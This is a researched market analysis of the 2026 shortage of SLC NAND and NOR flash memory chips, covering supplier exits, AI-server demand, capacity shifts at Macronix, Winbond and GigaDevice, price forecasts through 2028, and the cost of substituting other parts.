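TrendForce said in July, as Evertiq reports, that customers who had used low- to mid-density MLC NAND were starting to buy 4Gb and 8Gb SLC chips, which hold half a gigabyte and one gigabyte. A controller's 600 megabytes of software would fit on the 8Gb chip, even if the designer had originally picked a bigger MLC chip because the extra space was nearly free. Several gigabytes of maps and apps for a car's entertainment system would not fit, so its maker has to find other MLC chips or eMMC. Switching to SLC also requires some redesign and testing, which slows the move.

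Customers who do move from MLC to SLC need more factory capacity for the same amount of memory. MLC stores two bits in each cell and SLC stores one, so an 8Gb chip needs about four billion cells in MLC and about eight billion in SLC. On the same manufacturing process, the SLC version uses roughly twice as much silicon.

Even a small share of Samsung's old business would strain the remaining specialist makers. Replacing a tenth of Line 12's wafers would take 8,000 to 10,000 wafers a month, or 32% to 40% of Macronix's capacity. Actual demand for replacements was probably lower, since Line 12 may not have been full and its USB-drive customers did not need SLC.

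This migration from MLC was probably a minor cause of the rise in SLC NAND prices in the first half of the year and a more important one in the second. Prices had already more than doubled by the end of June, and TrendForce's June account of that rise mentions departing suppliers and precautionary buying, but not the migration. In July, TrendForce wrote in one place that customers were "considering" the change and in another that they had "begun migrating".

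MLC customers had a strong reason to look elsewhere. By May the spot price of a 64Gb MLC chip was between $20 and $28, three or four times its level at the end of 2025. (TrendForce reported in its headline that prices had tripled, but in the text that they had risen by more than 300%, which is more than fourfold.) Demand for SLC NAND was already growing before this price increase. Winbond (2025) reported shipping over 20% more bits of SLC NAND in the third quarter of 2025 than a year earlier.

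AI data centres also buy some SLC NAND. TrendForce says they use it in start-up drives and in write buffers, which hold incoming data before it moves to slower storage. The write buffers are doubtful evidence of demand for SLC chips, because many solid-state drives create theirs by storing one bit per cell in part of their ordinary TLC NAND. This gives them the speed of SLC without separate SLC chips. TrendForce gives no figure for either use.

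### How much NOR flash AI servers use

AI adds to demand for NOR flash more directly. TrendForce estimates, according to 蘇, that an AI server needs three to five times as much NOR flash as an ordinary one. Its retimers account for much of the difference.

An AI server moves data between its processors, network cards and drives at tens of billions of bits per second on each pair of wires. At that speed, a signal fades and blurs after a few tens of centimetres of circuit board. A retimer placed partway along the route recovers the bits from the degraded signal and sends out a clean copy. A server with eight AI processors can have many links long and fast enough to need a retimer, while an ordinary server has few.

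To do this, a retimer has to adjust itself to the wires on either side of it, using code that runs on a small built-in processor. Built-in flash is difficult or expensive on the advanced manufacturing processes that retimer makers use, so the retimer loads its code at power-on from a NOR chip next to it. It can't fetch the code from the server's main storage over its own link, because that link doesn't work until the retimer is running. Some designs let several retimers share a NOR chip, but separate chips are simpler to wire and limit the effect of a single failure to one link.

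Retimer code is small, so retimers raise the number of NOR chips in a server much more than the number of bits. They therefore can't be the main reason for the shortage of chips of 256Mb and above. Those chips more likely hold the server's start-up firmware and the software for its management controller, a small separate computer that lets operators restart and repair the server remotely. The chips used for these purposes are growing in capacity. According to 鉅亨網, Macronix said in October that data-centre customers were moving from 512Mb chips to 1Gb and 2Gb chips, and a 2Gb chip has four times as many bits as a 512Mb chip.

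The threefold to fivefold figure can also make AI's share of demand look larger than it is. Suppose 15 of every 100 new servers are AI servers and each uses four times as much NOR flash as an ordinary one. The 85 ordinary servers need 85 units and the AI servers need 60, for a total of 145 units, which is 45% more than if all 100 were ordinary. Servers are only one market for NOR flash, so the percentage increase in total demand is smaller.

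Estimates of the number of NOR chips in a rack of AI servers conflict. Blocks and Files cites a report in Taiwan's Commercial Times of up to 30 chips per rack, while Winbond's figure is 500 to 600. The Commercial Times also estimates that Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack with 72 AI processors, contains up to $600 worth of NOR chips. At 30 chips per rack, each would cost $20, which is a lot for boot memory at early 2026 prices. The newspaper's 30 chips probably belong to one server, not the whole rack. The NVL72 contains 18 servers, so it would hold 540 chips at an average of about $1.11 each, which is believable if most of them are small.

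If customers installed 100,000 of these racks in a year, with 7.2 million AI processors, the NOR flash in them would cost $60 million at that price. That is about 2% of world NOR flash sales in 2024, which were $2.8 billion. The calculation leaves out network switches and AI servers with other companies' processors. It also relies on one newspaper's figure from before most of the price rises. AI's real share of the market could be several times higher and still be small.

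By contrast, Macronix attributes 47% of its NOR revenue to data centres, about $160 million in the third quarter alone, but that figure is for its "computing" category, which also includes PCs and ordinary servers. On the October call, one investor asked whether the demand came from a few AI-server customers or from ordinary servers, and the company replied that most high-capacity NOR flash was related to the newest data centres. Another asked what share of the category's volume went to data centres, and the chairman said the proportion was not important. Macronix also concentrates on high-capacity chips, so its sales probably depend more on data centres than the market as a whole does.

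A small increase in demand can still raise prices sharply. Boot memory is a tiny part of the cost of a car or a server, but the product won't start without it, so few buyers give it up when the price rises. If doubling the price reduces purchases by only 7%, then a 7% gap between supply and demand is enough to double the price. AI servers could therefore be a leading cause of the shortage of large NOR chips even if they use far less than half of them.

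### Macronix's choice between NOR and NAND

Macronix had spare capacity a year before the worst of the shortage. In the third quarter of 2025, it blamed low factory usage and excess inventory for its poor margins, and its NOR revenue fell 6% from the previous quarter, according to the Taipei Times. By April 2026, its 12-inch factories, which process larger, more modern wafers, were at full capacity.

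NAND took up much of the capacity at Macronix. The company's eMMC revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was nearly 40 times that of a year earlier, when it was only starting to sell eMMC. Taiwanese newspapers cited by TrendForce attribute the growth to Samsung's exit from MLC NAND. Macronix makes NOR flash, NAND and ROM in the same factories and says it divides capacity among them flexibly, so the difference between DRAM and NAND equipment doesn't matter here. It could shift wafers from NOR flash to NAND within a production cycle or two.

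In the third quarter, Macronix shipped about 12% fewer bits of NOR flash but earned 21% more from it, because revenue per bit rose by about 37%. The company attributes all its current growth to higher prices.

Macronix benefited from switching capacity from NOR flash to NAND. At third-quarter prices, the NOR flash it no longer shipped would have been worth about NT$1.5 billion, while its NAND revenue grew by about NT$3.2 billion. Some of that growth came from higher NAND prices and would have happened anyway, but a company with full factories had good reason to switch. The loss of 12-inch NOR capacity may also have been larger than 12%, because Macronix has converted an older 8-inch factory to NOR flash, which would have offset part of the loss.

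AI demand did not take the NOR capacity that Macronix cut. AI data centres were the biggest customers for those chips, and Macronix moved the wafers to NAND. The largest use of its eMMC, which is built on NAND, is communications, and the company names satellites as the part that is growing. Data-centre customers had priority for the remaining NOR flash, so the cut fell mainly on other uses, 黃 reports.

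Macronix's cut was small relative to the world market. The company ranks below GigaDevice, which had about 19% of the NOR flash market in 2024. Even if Macronix had the same share, a 12% cut would remove no more than about 2.3% of world supply. Macronix had been reducing NOR capacity since before January, when TrendForce first reported the change, so the full effect is larger than this one-quarter figure. But Winbond was aiming to raise its NOR capacity by 30–40% in 2026, and TrendForce expected NOR makers' combined output to grow slightly that year. NOR flash is short mostly because demand grew faster than output, whereas SLC NAND output shrank.

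Infineon's *AI demand resets memory market priorities tightening NOR flash availability* argues that what happened at Macronix is happening across the smaller memory companies. When Samsung, SK hynix and Micron neglect cheaper DRAM and NAND, buyers turn to firms such as Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice. Those firms' DRAM, NAND and NOR products compete for wafers and for the machines that test finished chips, and NOR flash gets less of both because the other two are growing faster and earning more. Infineon sells NOR flash and uses the article to present itself as a dependable supplier, and the article gives no figures for NOR flash. But the mechanism it describes matches Macronix's accounts, and Winbond makes all three kinds of memory. HBM could also affect NOR flash indirectly, if Winbond used capacity for the older DRAM that the large makers had dropped. No published wafer count shows whether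 it did.

Some of the missing capacity was never built. The Taipei Times reported that in October 2023, during the last slump, Macronix cut that year's investment from NT$9 billion to NT$7.9 billion and said it would halt expansion the next year while it sold off inventory. That decision had nothing to do with AI. It didn't matter while the factories were half idle, but it left Macronix with little room to grow when orders returned. When Macronix later ordered new machines, other chipmakers, including the processor manufacturer TSMC, were buying so much equipment that most of Macronix's would not arrive until the first half of 2027. The AI boom is behind much of their expansion, so it has also delayed relief from a shortage that the earlier cuts helped cause.

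### Buying ahead of need

The cycle view centres on stockpiling, and TrendForce reports that customers did stockpile SLC NAND in the second quarter of 2026. They had done the same with MLC NAND a year earlier. Within weeks of Samsung's notice, customers were ordering early and committing to volumes, and prices rose sharply.

An end-of-life notice makes such buying almost compulsory. For example, a company that uses 10,000 of one Kioxia chip each quarter and plans to keep making its product for another five years would have to order 200,000 chips by 30 September 2026. If Kioxia delivers them evenly over the nine quarters to the end of 2028, the company will receive about 22,000 a quarter, more than twice what it uses, even though its production has not changed. Samsung, Kioxia and Micron all sent notices, and the final order dates for Micron's SLC NAND and Kioxia's 2D chips fell within a month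 of each other, so a lot of this buying probably happened in the summer of 2026.

Orders of this kind are not speculative. Micron made all orders for the parts in its January notice non-cancellable if they had not shipped by 2 June, so a customer who ordered three times what it needed would have had to pay for all of it. By contrast, buyers who are only worried about allocation can place the same order with two suppliers and cancel one, and outsiders can't tell how many did. TrendForce doesn't estimate how much of the second quarter's demand was precautionary.

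The evidence of stockpiling is weaker for NOR flash. TrendForce's June account mentions stockpiling only for SLC NAND. On Macronix's October call, an investor asked whether customers would keep restocking in 2027, and the company said they would, though perhaps not on the same scale as in 2026. This implies that customers stored some of what they bought in 2026, but Macronix was speaking about all its products, not just NOR flash.

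The large makers' notices set off precautionary buying of SLC and MLC NAND. That buying can explain why prices jumped so quickly in the second quarter, but few companies would have had any reason to stockpile without the loss of suppliers.

### What each cause explains

The ratings below are judgements, since nobody publishes the wafer counts or customer orders that would allow a proper calculation.

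| Cause | Effect on SLC NAND | Effect on NOR flash | AI's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large makers leaving flat NAND | Large | Small, and mostly indirect | Sped up an exit already under way |
| MLC buyers switching chips | Moderate, mainly from mid-2026 | Little | Indirect |
| AI servers' own use | Small | Large at 256Mb and above | Direct |
| Specialists moving capacity to other memory | Uncertain, since some of it went to SLC NAND | Moderate | Mostly indirect |
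| Precautionary buying | Large in the second quarter | Probably moderate | Indirect |

By September, TrendForce expected prices for NOR chips of 128Mb and below to level off and prices for larger chips to double again. This gives some support to the high rating for AI servers. Makers can produce both sizes on the same kinds of line, so if lost factory space were the main cause of the shortage, the small chips should have stayed about as scarce as the large ones. But the difference may have other causes, because Chinese companies were adding capacity mainly for the small chips, and car makers as well as data centres were buying more of the large ones.

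The exit view better explains the shortage of SLC NAND. Samsung told customers it was ending MLC NAND while NAND was still cheap, and Kioxia's planar chips were aging regardless of AI demand. Without the AI boom, SLC NAND would probably still have become harder to buy in 2026 or soon after, but prices would have risen less and customers would have had more time to adjust. We can't confidently say that large NOR chips would also have become scarce, because in late 2025 the biggest problem at one of their main makers was too few orders.

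## How long the shortage will last

SLC NAND and NOR flash of 256Mb and above will probably stay scarce through 2027, because makers are using most of their new factory space for other kinds of memory. Lower-capacity NOR chips are already becoming easier to buy. A drop in demand could end the shortage before new supply does. The price of mainstream NAND fell sharply in November 2026.

### Third-quarter results

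The makers can afford to expand. In the third quarter of 2026, Winbond, Macronix and GigaDevice each had a gross margin of about 70% and at least roughly triple the revenue of a year earlier.

| Company | Revenue | Growth in a year | Gross margin | Net profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winbond | NT$82.3 billion | 278% | 70.6% | NT$35.4 billion |
| Macronix | NT$24.2 billion | 195% | 70.5% | NT$11.0 billion |
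| GigaDevice | 8.7 billion yuan | 226% | 70.3% | 4.2 billion yuan |

黃 gives the figures for the two Taiwanese companies. GigaDevice's revenue and profit come from 每日经济新闻's *兆易创新，业绩炸裂！朱一明、葛卫东持仓未动* (2026), and its margin from 中财网's *兆易创新量价齐升驱动盈利暴增 存储景气+MCU放量双轮驱动* (2026), a digest of brokers' notes. These totals cover much more than flash, because GigaDevice also sells DRAM and microcontrollers. Winbond's total includes DRAM and its subsidiary Nuvoton, as Han (2026) notes in *Winbond profit surges 12-fold in 3Q26 as gross margin tops 70%*.

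GigaDevice's net profit fell 22% from the second quarter, but only because its investments lost value after large gains earlier in the year. Profit from its ordinary business rose 31%.

Macronix's operations brought in NT$13.4 billion in cash during the quarter, according to 黃. At that rate, the company could pay for its NT$37.8 billion expansion in under three quarters. But it spent only NT$4.4 billion on capital investment in those three months, probably because many of the machines it wants have not arrived.

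### Why new capacity takes so long

Macronix planned the first NT$22 billion of its expansion at the start of 2026 and added NT$15.8 billion in July. Machines for the first stage began arriving in 2026, and the company expects to sell chips from them in the second half of 2027. The second-stage machines will not arrive until the second half or end of 2027, 鉅亨網 reports, so their output will come in 2028. Each stage therefore takes about a year and a half or longer from decision to output, even though Macronix already has the factory.

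After a machine arrives, engineers connect it to power, gases and vacuum pumps, then run test wafers until its results match those of the other machines on the line. Macronix's chairman, Miin Wu, said in October that customers were watching the expansion closely, but that the machines could not produce chips to ship until they had been installed and tested, according to 黃. Each wafer then spends months in production, so engineers may wait that long to see the full effect of a change.

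A new line's yield, the share of its chips that work, is low at first. If a line starts 5,000 wafers a month and each wafer has room for 1,000 chips, it produces 2.5 million good chips a month when half of them work and 4.5 million when 90% do. Supply can therefore keep growing for some time after the last machine is running, as the yield improves.

New chips are further delayed while customers test them and design them into products, according to TrendForce's September research, relayed by 蘇. This may take a maker of cheap gadgets a few months, while a car-parts maker can take a year or more. New output therefore tends to reach consumer products first, which helps explain why the shortage of small NOR chips is easing before the others.

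Expanding production takes years longer when it requires a new building. In November, Winbond's board approved NT$73.2 billion to build and equip a second module at its Kaohsiung factory. Construction starts on 29 December 2026, but Winbond expects only small shipments in the second half of 2029 and full output in 2030, according to 三立新聞網. By then, the market could easily be oversupplied again.

In June, TrendForce saw no large expansion plans, although Winbond and Macronix had already announced big budgets. Three months later, it reported higher spending. The June report was still a fairly good guide to how many extra chips to expect in 2026, because Winbond expected to start only about 10% more wafers that year.

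### What each supplier is adding

The table includes planned reductions as well as additions, because some makers will still be withdrawing SLC NAND while others expand.

| Supplier | Change | When it affects supply | Chips affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winbond | Move to finer NOR processes | Under way | NOR flash |
| Winbond | Second Kaohsiung module | Late 2029 to 2030 | No breakdown published |
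| Macronix | First NT$22 billion of expansion | Second half of 2027 | Mostly 3D NAND and eMMC |
| Macronix | Further NT$15.8 billion | 2028 | Mostly 3D NAND and eMMC |
| Macronix | Stacked (3D) NOR flash | Late 2027 at the earliest | NOR flash of 2Gb and 4Gb |
| GigaDevice | NOR production at foundries abroad | Output recovering since mid-2026 | NOR flash |
| GigaDevice | More SLC NAND on a 24nm process | Under way | SLC NAND |
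| Infineon | Sale of its NOR business to Winbond | Second half of 2027 | NOR flash, with no new capacity announced |
| Micron | Last shipments of discontinued parts | By September 2027 | Some SLC NAND and NOR flash |
| Kioxia | Last shipments of flat NAND | By the end of 2028 | SLC, MLC and TLC NAND |

Winbond is the supplier most likely to ease the shortage of large NOR chips. Its NT$42.1 billion budget for 2026, a record when the board approved it, covers DRAM, NOR flash and SLC NAND at two sites, according to TrendForce. Part of the money pays instalments on multi-year projects, and Winbond has not published how much goes to each product.

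Winbond expected to ship 30–40% more bits in 2026 while starting about 10% more wafers, so each wafer would have to hold 18–27% more bits. In NOR flash, the increase comes from full 45nm production and the move to finer processes. Bits per wafer rise less than the smaller cells alone would allow, because the circuits around the cells shrink much less. Winbond had sold all its 2027 capacity by February 2026, so most of the extra chips will go to customers who have already booked capacity.

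The analyst 紀緯明, cited in *華邦電出貨暴增67%、環球晶拚賺18元、PC半導體為何逢逆風？* (蘇, 2026), expects Winbond's bit shipments to grow 67% in 2027 and its 16nm capacity to rise from about 2,000 wafers a month to 16,000. The article links this growth to demand for NOR flash in servers. But Winbond uses its 16nm process for DRAM, so most of the extra bits will probably be DRAM rather than NOR flash.

Macronix will add no NOR capacity. Its new machines will mostly make 3D NAND for eMMC, with a 96-layer version as the main product in 2027. This could still help buyers of SLC NAND, because customers who lost their MLC supplier could use eMMC instead of large SLC chips.

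This plan also poses a risk to SLC buyers. Macronix told investors that 96-layer NAND is much more profitable than flat NAND and that the company will gradually reduce the number of processes it runs. Wu has not announced any withdrawal from SLC NAND, but both points give Macronix a reason to make fewer flat chips.

Macronix's stacked NOR flash could eventually help data centres. The company says that new designs in July and October fixed the problems that had held the project back, and it expects to launch 2Gb and 4Gb chips within one to two years. Customers would then have to approve a new kind of chip that Macronix has never sold before, so large deliveries before 2028 seem unlikely.

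**GigaDevice** had about 19.4% of the 2025 market for serial NOR flash, the common type, according to the research firm Omdia, cited by 每日经济新闻. It is upgrading its manufacturing process for NOR chips above 32Mb. TrendForce expected its output to recover gradually in the second half of 2026, after moving some production to foundries (contract manufacturers) abroad. The company is mass-producing 45nm NOR flash, according to a digest of brokers' notes by 中财网.

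GigaDevice may matter more for SLC NAND, because it is expanding there while larger companies leave. The same digest mentions growing production on a 24nm process, and the later one says the increase is going smoothly. The research firm Web-Feet ranks GigaDevice sixth in SLC NAND in 2025, with 7.1% of the market. CIC's figure for 2024 was only about 2.5%, but the two firms may define the market differently, so GigaDevice's share may not have tripled. Even if its share is 7.1%, doubling its SLC output would add only about 7% to world supply.

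**Other Chinese makers** are harder to assess. Fabless companies such as XTX can grow only as fast as their foundries supply them with wafers. TrendForce expects more Chinese supply mainly in NOR flash of 128Mb and below. China's largest NAND maker, YMTC, specialises in stacked NAND and has slightly reduced its expansion plans, so it will probably add little to the supply of small planar chips. None of these companies has published how many extra wafers of SLC NAND it will make in 2027. This makes any forecast very uncertain, because even a few thousand wafers a month would matter in such a small market.

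In October, an investor asked Macronix how Chinese expansion would affect SLC NAND and eMMC. The company declined to comment on other firms' plans but said it would not cut prices to win orders. It has little need to cut them during a shortage, but it might decide differently if its factories were half empty.

Infineon is leaving the NOR flash market. Evertiq's *Infineon to sell NOR Flash and F-RAM business to Winbond* (2026) reports that Winbond will pay $1.12 billion in cash for the business, which also includes F-RAM, another memory that keeps its contents without power. Winbond will run the business as a separate company in Silicon Valley. *Infineon exits NOR Flash with US$1.12 billion sale to Winbond* (Han and Chen, 2026) reports that the new company will be called Spansion, after the American company that created its main product line.

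TrendForce estimates that the sale would give Winbond about 34% of the NOR market, according to ServerNews' *Winbond купила бизнес Infineon по производству памяти NOR и FRAM* (2026). Infineon's business is nearly half the size of Winbond's existing NOR operations, which implies shares of roughly 23% for Winbond and 11% for Infineon. Regulators still have to approve the deal, and the companies hope to complete it in the second half of 2027.

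The sale adds no chips. Winbond is spending almost as much on it as Macronix is spending on its whole expansion, but neither Winbond nor Infineon has announced extra wafers as part of the deal. A car-parts maker that has approved chips from both companies, so that one can cover for the other, will end up depending on a single company for both. In the longer run, Winbond may invest more in NOR flash than Infineon would have, since Infineon wanted to spend its money elsewhere.

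Micron and Kioxia are reducing supply and will deliver their discontinued chips only to customers who ordered in time. Customers who ordered too few will have to look for another supplier later, perhaps after the market has begun to ease for other buyers.

### The November fall in NAND prices

Mainstream NAND prices had risen for about 18 months when the market began to weaken. *NAND prices face pressure as end demand freezes in 4Q26* (Han, 2026) reports that suppliers said in early November that demand remained but prices could no longer rise. Kioxia also became more cautious about the next quarter.

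Spot prices then fell by an average of about 20%, over two weeks according to TechSpot's *NAND flash prices fell 20% in the last two weeks* (2026), but over a month according to the Seoul Economic Daily article it cites. Bank of America figures in the same report show that the price of a 512Gb chip fell 32% from the previous quarter to $14.30, and that of a 1Tb chip fell 19% to $24.90. These prices are for chips still on the wafer, which other companies package into memory cards and drives.

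TrendForce now expects contract prices for NAND to start falling in the second quarter of 2027, a quarter earlier than it had forecast. It gives two reasons. Chinese cloud companies are cutting orders for business solid-state drives because they have large stocks, cannot get enough AI processors and are earning money from AI more slowly than they had hoped. Consumers worldwide are also putting off purchases because prices are high.

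The first of these reasons was new. According to Evertiq, TrendForce had already described in early October how shops were struggling to sell NAND products at record prices and phone makers were drawing on their stocks of eMMC. Business drives were then the only category of memory in which it expected price rises to speed up. North American demand for them should remain strong through 2027, but because of the Chinese cuts, AI demand no longer supports the whole NAND market as firmly as it did in the summer.

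How far prices fall will depend partly on how quickly the Chinese companies use up their stocks. TrendForce also names approvals for new American data centres as a factor. Most NAND makers are still investing in new processes, so supply will keep growing while demand weakens.

### Whether the fall will spread

Mainstream NAND can get much cheaper without helping buyers of the older chips. In May 2026, a 64Gb MLC chip cost $20–28 on the spot market. The 512Gb chip that sold for $14.30 in November holds eight times as much, so it cost less than a tenth as much per bit. The difference in dates and the lower price of bare chips compared with packaged ones can each explain at most a small part of that gap. Buyers would not have paid so much for the older chip if they could easily have used the newer one.

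The large makers can't quickly switch spare stacked NAND capacity to SLC NAND either, and the shortage might be over by the time customers had approved the new chips. The makers may be more willing to try when dense NAND prices are lower, but they are unlikely to ease the shortage in 2027.

Weak demand for electronics can reduce demand for the memory chips inside them. When households put off buying laptops, laptop makers need fewer NOR chips for the motherboards. 紀緯明, the analyst cited by 蘇, says makers of PC chips are planning for customers to take 5–10% less in the fourth quarter of 2026 than in the third, with weakness continuing into early 2027. This has already happened with older DRAM. GigaDevice reported in November that large price rises had reduced demand from consumer electronics and eased the shortage, though they had not ended it.

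If the Chinese cloud companies build fewer AI servers because they can't get processors, they will also need fewer of the NOR flash chips that go into those servers. Nobody has published how much NOR flash these companies buy, and strong demand in North America may make up for the drop.

The shortage could also ease if eMMC made from ordinary stacked NAND becomes cheap and plentiful. Some customers who moved from MLC to large SLC chips could then choose eMMC instead. Macronix, which moved wafers from NOR flash to NAND in the third quarter, would earn less from doing so and might stop. Any relief would take several quarters, because customers would first have to redesign their products.

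Falling prices can also change how buyers behave. A purchasing manager holding six months of SLC NAND may decide that three months is enough after reading that NAND prices are down 20%, even though those prices are for a different chip. This is the fastest way a price fall could spread, and the hardest to predict because outsiders cannot see how much stock customers hold.

### How long-term agreements could deepen a fall

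Han reported that Macronix warned in July about long-term agreements. For example, a router maker that is afraid of running out might agree to take 100,000 chips a quarter for two years. If its sales drop to 70,000 routers a quarter after one year, it still has to take 100,000 chips and puts 30,000 a quarter into storage. Without the agreement, it would cut its orders to 70,000, and the supplier would see at once that demand had weakened.

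By the end of the second year, the company has 120,000 spare chips, enough for about five months. It then orders nothing until they are gone. The supplier, whose order book has been full for a year, may have bought more machines by then. This customer's orders now fall from 100,000 to zero, although its real needs fell by only 30%.

The fall would be worst if many agreements ended together. In the summer of 2026, some of Winbond's customers were negotiating agreements for 2029 and 2030, and Winbond's new Kaohsiung module should reach full output in 2030. If those customers sign and later find they have ordered too much, their agreements could end just as the new supply arrives.

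Long-term agreements can also make a fall in prices less steep. If they fix a price or a minimum, the supplier has a steady income and less need to sell chips cheaply elsewhere. TrendForce found in October that pricing terms in such agreements were slowing some suppliers' price increases for server DRAM, and similar terms could slow decreases. But the terms help only if the supplier is willing to enforce them. If the market price halves, a large customer will ask for a new deal, and the supplier may well agree in order to keep the customer.

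Nobody has published how much NOR flash and SLC NAND is under long-term agreements. Macronix had signed none by late October, so its customers can cut their orders as soon as their own sales weaken. A fall in demand could therefore show up in Macronix's monthly revenue before Winbond's.

GigaDevice's contract liabilities, mostly money that customers have paid for goods not yet delivered, rose 173% in the third quarter to 1.24 billion yuan, according to 中财网. The brokers take this as a sign of strong orders, but the sum equals only about 13 days of the company's sales, and some of it is probably for DRAM. Customers were keen to secure chips, but most had not paid far in advance.

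### Large NOR chips

The shortage of NOR flash chips of 256Mb and above will probably continue through 2027 and start to ease in 2028. Winbond's president, Pei-Ming Chen, told investors in November that prices could still rise because makers of AI servers, cars and network equipment were buying these chips. He also said that memory supply in general might stay tight into 2028.

The numbers partly support him, although he is selling the chips. DIGITIMES forecast in late October that shipments of server processors would rise 46% in 2027. If servers take a third of all large NOR chips, which is only a guess, that growth would raise total demand for them by about 15%, even if each server used no more NOR flash than before. Winbond has about a quarter of the whole NOR market. If it increased its NOR output by 30–40% in 2027, the target it set for all its memory in 2026, it would add 7–10% to world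 supply. GigaDevice and the smaller makers would have to provide the rest of the increase while Macronix adds nothing.

Prices will probably rise much more slowly than in 2026. GigaDevice told investors on 3 November that it expected "mild" increases for large NOR chips for some time, according to 金融界's *兆易创新预计SLC NAND Flash供应短缺将持续较长时间* (2026). But GigaDevice also described its NOR price rises in the first half of 2026 as mild, while TrendForce estimated that contract prices across the market had more than doubled. The company may sell more small chips, or may have raised its prices later than its rivals. Either way, its forecast points to further increases but doesn't indicate how large they will be.

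GigaDevice could also end the shortage earlier than expected. It already sells NOR chips of up to 2Gb, and its foundries abroad may make it more acceptable to customers who do not want chips made in China. A slump in spending on AI data centres would bring relief even sooner. Macronix has concentrated its NOR business on data centres, so it would then have to offer those chips to automotive and industrial customers again.

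### Small NOR chips

The shortage of NOR flash of 128Mb and below has probably passed its peak. In September, TrendForce still expected prices to rise 10–20% in the fourth quarter. Seven weeks later, GigaDevice, the second-largest NOR maker, expected prices of its small and medium NOR chips to stay stable. GigaDevice would benefit from persuading customers that prices were about to rise, so its forecast is fairly convincing.

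Prices could fall in 2027 as more Chinese output arrives and demand for PCs and gadgets weakens. GigaDevice's general manager, 何卫, said on 17 November that demand normally dips in the fourth quarter and stays low in the first, according to 东方财富网's *兆易创新：端侧AI等领域有突破，对未来充满信心* (2026). A weak first quarter alone would therefore be poor evidence of a lasting fall, and the second quarter will be a better test.

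Prices seem unlikely to return to early 2025 levels in 2027. Brokers attribute part of GigaDevice's record margin to foundry charges rising more slowly than chip prices. When those charges catch up, fabless makers will have less room to cut prices. Foundries and memory makers can also use many of the same machines for other chips, and will if small NOR flash becomes unprofitable again.

### SLC NAND

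SLC NAND will probably take the longest to recover. GigaDevice expects the shortage to continue "for a relatively long time" because new capacity is slow to produce chips. It is much more pessimistic about SLC NAND than about small NOR flash. Wu also said in October that SLC NAND was still in short supply. Chen was positive about the market for 2027 but did not forecast a price.

Supply will remain fragile even as the specialists expand. GigaDevice is increasing production from a small base, Winbond has to divide its factories between SLC NAND and very profitable DRAM, and most of Macronix's new machines will make something else. Micron and Kioxia will be shipping their last orders at the same time. Buyers without contracts will probably struggle until at least the end of 2027, and supply will probably improve unevenly during 2028.

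Stockpiles could make SLC NAND seem plentiful before then. For several quarters, customers who placed last orders with Kioxia or Micron will receive more chips than they use, so they will have little reason to buy from anyone else. Prices may fall during that time. When the stocks run out, some of these companies will need a new supplier, and those that planned badly could face a second, smaller shortage around 2029.

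Lasting relief will probably come first for 4Gb and 8Gb chips, where customers who left MLC have been competing with existing SLC buyers. Starting in late 2027, Macronix's new eMMC could draw away some of those former MLC customers. An 8Gb chip uses roughly as many memory cells as eight 1Gb chips, so even a modest number of departures would free useful capacity to make the smaller chips that routers and factory controllers need.

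## Whether product makers can switch to other parts

Most product makers can switch to a different memory chip, but the change can take from a month to two years or more, and several of the alternatives were also scarce in 2026. The effort depends on how much of the circuit board and software has to change. The table gives rough estimates for one ordinary product, assuming an engineer costs $15,000 a month. The estimates exclude laboratory fees and the approvals that cars and medical devices need.

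| Change | Engineer-months | Cost | Time until production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind of chip, another supplier | 0.5–2 | $7,500–30,000 | 1–3 months |
| Different density | 0.5–3 | $7,500–45,000 | 1–4 months |
| Smaller firmware | 2–12 | $30,000–180,000 | 2–6 months |
| eMMC in place of raw NAND | 4–15 | $60,000–225,000 | 4–9 months |
| SLC NAND in place of NOR flash | 8–30 | $120,000–450,000 | 6–12 months |
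| New processor with MRAM or ReRAM inside | 30 or more | $450,000 or more | 1–2 years or more |

### The same kind of chip from another supplier

Serial NOR chips from different makers often fit the same place on the board and respond to the same basic read command, but the software still has to recognise the new chip. At start-up it usually reads a maker code and a device code, and it may stop if neither is in its list. Trenz Electronic's *PCN-20210216 TE0712-02 DDR3, Flash Change and Product Update* (2021) records such a swap on a processor board, where the maker code changed from 01h to 9Dh and the device code from 18h to 19h.

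Fast reading causes more trouble. To read over four or eight wires instead of one, the processor has to change a setting whose location varies by chip maker, then wait a set number of clock cycles between sending an address and reading the data. If the wait is wrong, it reads shifted data and the program crashes. A wait that is slightly too short may work on an engineer's desk but fail in a hot cabinet.

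In August 2026, a developer was looking for a 512Mb NOR chip for the STM32N6, an STMicroelectronics processor without built-in program flash. In *Unavailablity of NOR Flash*, the developer, El_Chez (2026), reported that the recommended Macronix chips were out of stock everywhere. Another user listed other approved parts, but those were also sold out. A third suggested chips from Infineon, Micron, GigaDevice and Winbond, and advised matching the interface, voltage and package. But the GigaDevice chip holds only 256Mb, the Infineon chips run at 3 volts instead of 1.8, and one of the two Winbond series is NAND.

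Older parallel NOR chips, which use dozens of pins, are harder to replace. When Micron discontinued three families of them some years ago, PHYTEC, a German maker of processor modules, reported in *LPN 271e 6* that every possible replacement needed a new circuit board.

SLC NAND chips from different makers usually match in pins and package, but they handle errors differently. Some correct errors on the chip, while others need the processor to do it. Redeweb's *Flash memory supply*, written during the pandemic shortage, describes a Kioxia chip that needs the processor to correct up to eight wrong bits in every 512 bytes. When five or six bits are wrong, the firmware rewrites the whole block before the errors become uncorrectable. Each rewrite wears the chip, even if the product has saved nothing new. A replacement with a slightly higher error rate needs more rewrites, so it can pass every test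 and still wear out years early.

### A different density

A larger chip is often the easiest substitute, since the old software still fits. For NOR flash, the main obstacle arises when the replacement is larger than 128Mb. Older read commands carry a 24-bit address, which can reach only the first 128Mb (16 megabytes), so a 256Mb chip needs longer addresses for its upper half. If the device restarts while the chip is still set to receive long addresses, the processor may send a short one and read the wrong data. The device then hangs until someone cuts the power. Designers can prevent this with a reset wire to the chip, but an existing board may not have one.

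The shortage also eases at about 128Mb and below, so a product that moves from 128Mb to 256Mb will need a scarcer chip, while one that moves from 256Mb to 128Mb will need a more available one.

Fleischer (2026), in *Designing Hardware in a Memory Shortage*, advises engineers to write firmware that accepts several chip sizes from the start. Chips with the same stated capacity can differ slightly in actual capacity, so a software image that fills one may not fit another. In June 2026, Raspberry Pi's *PCN 52* (2026) announced extra eMMC suppliers for the Compute Module 5, a small computer that other companies build into their products. Seven weeks later, Raspberry Pi added a warning about eMMC size to the notice.

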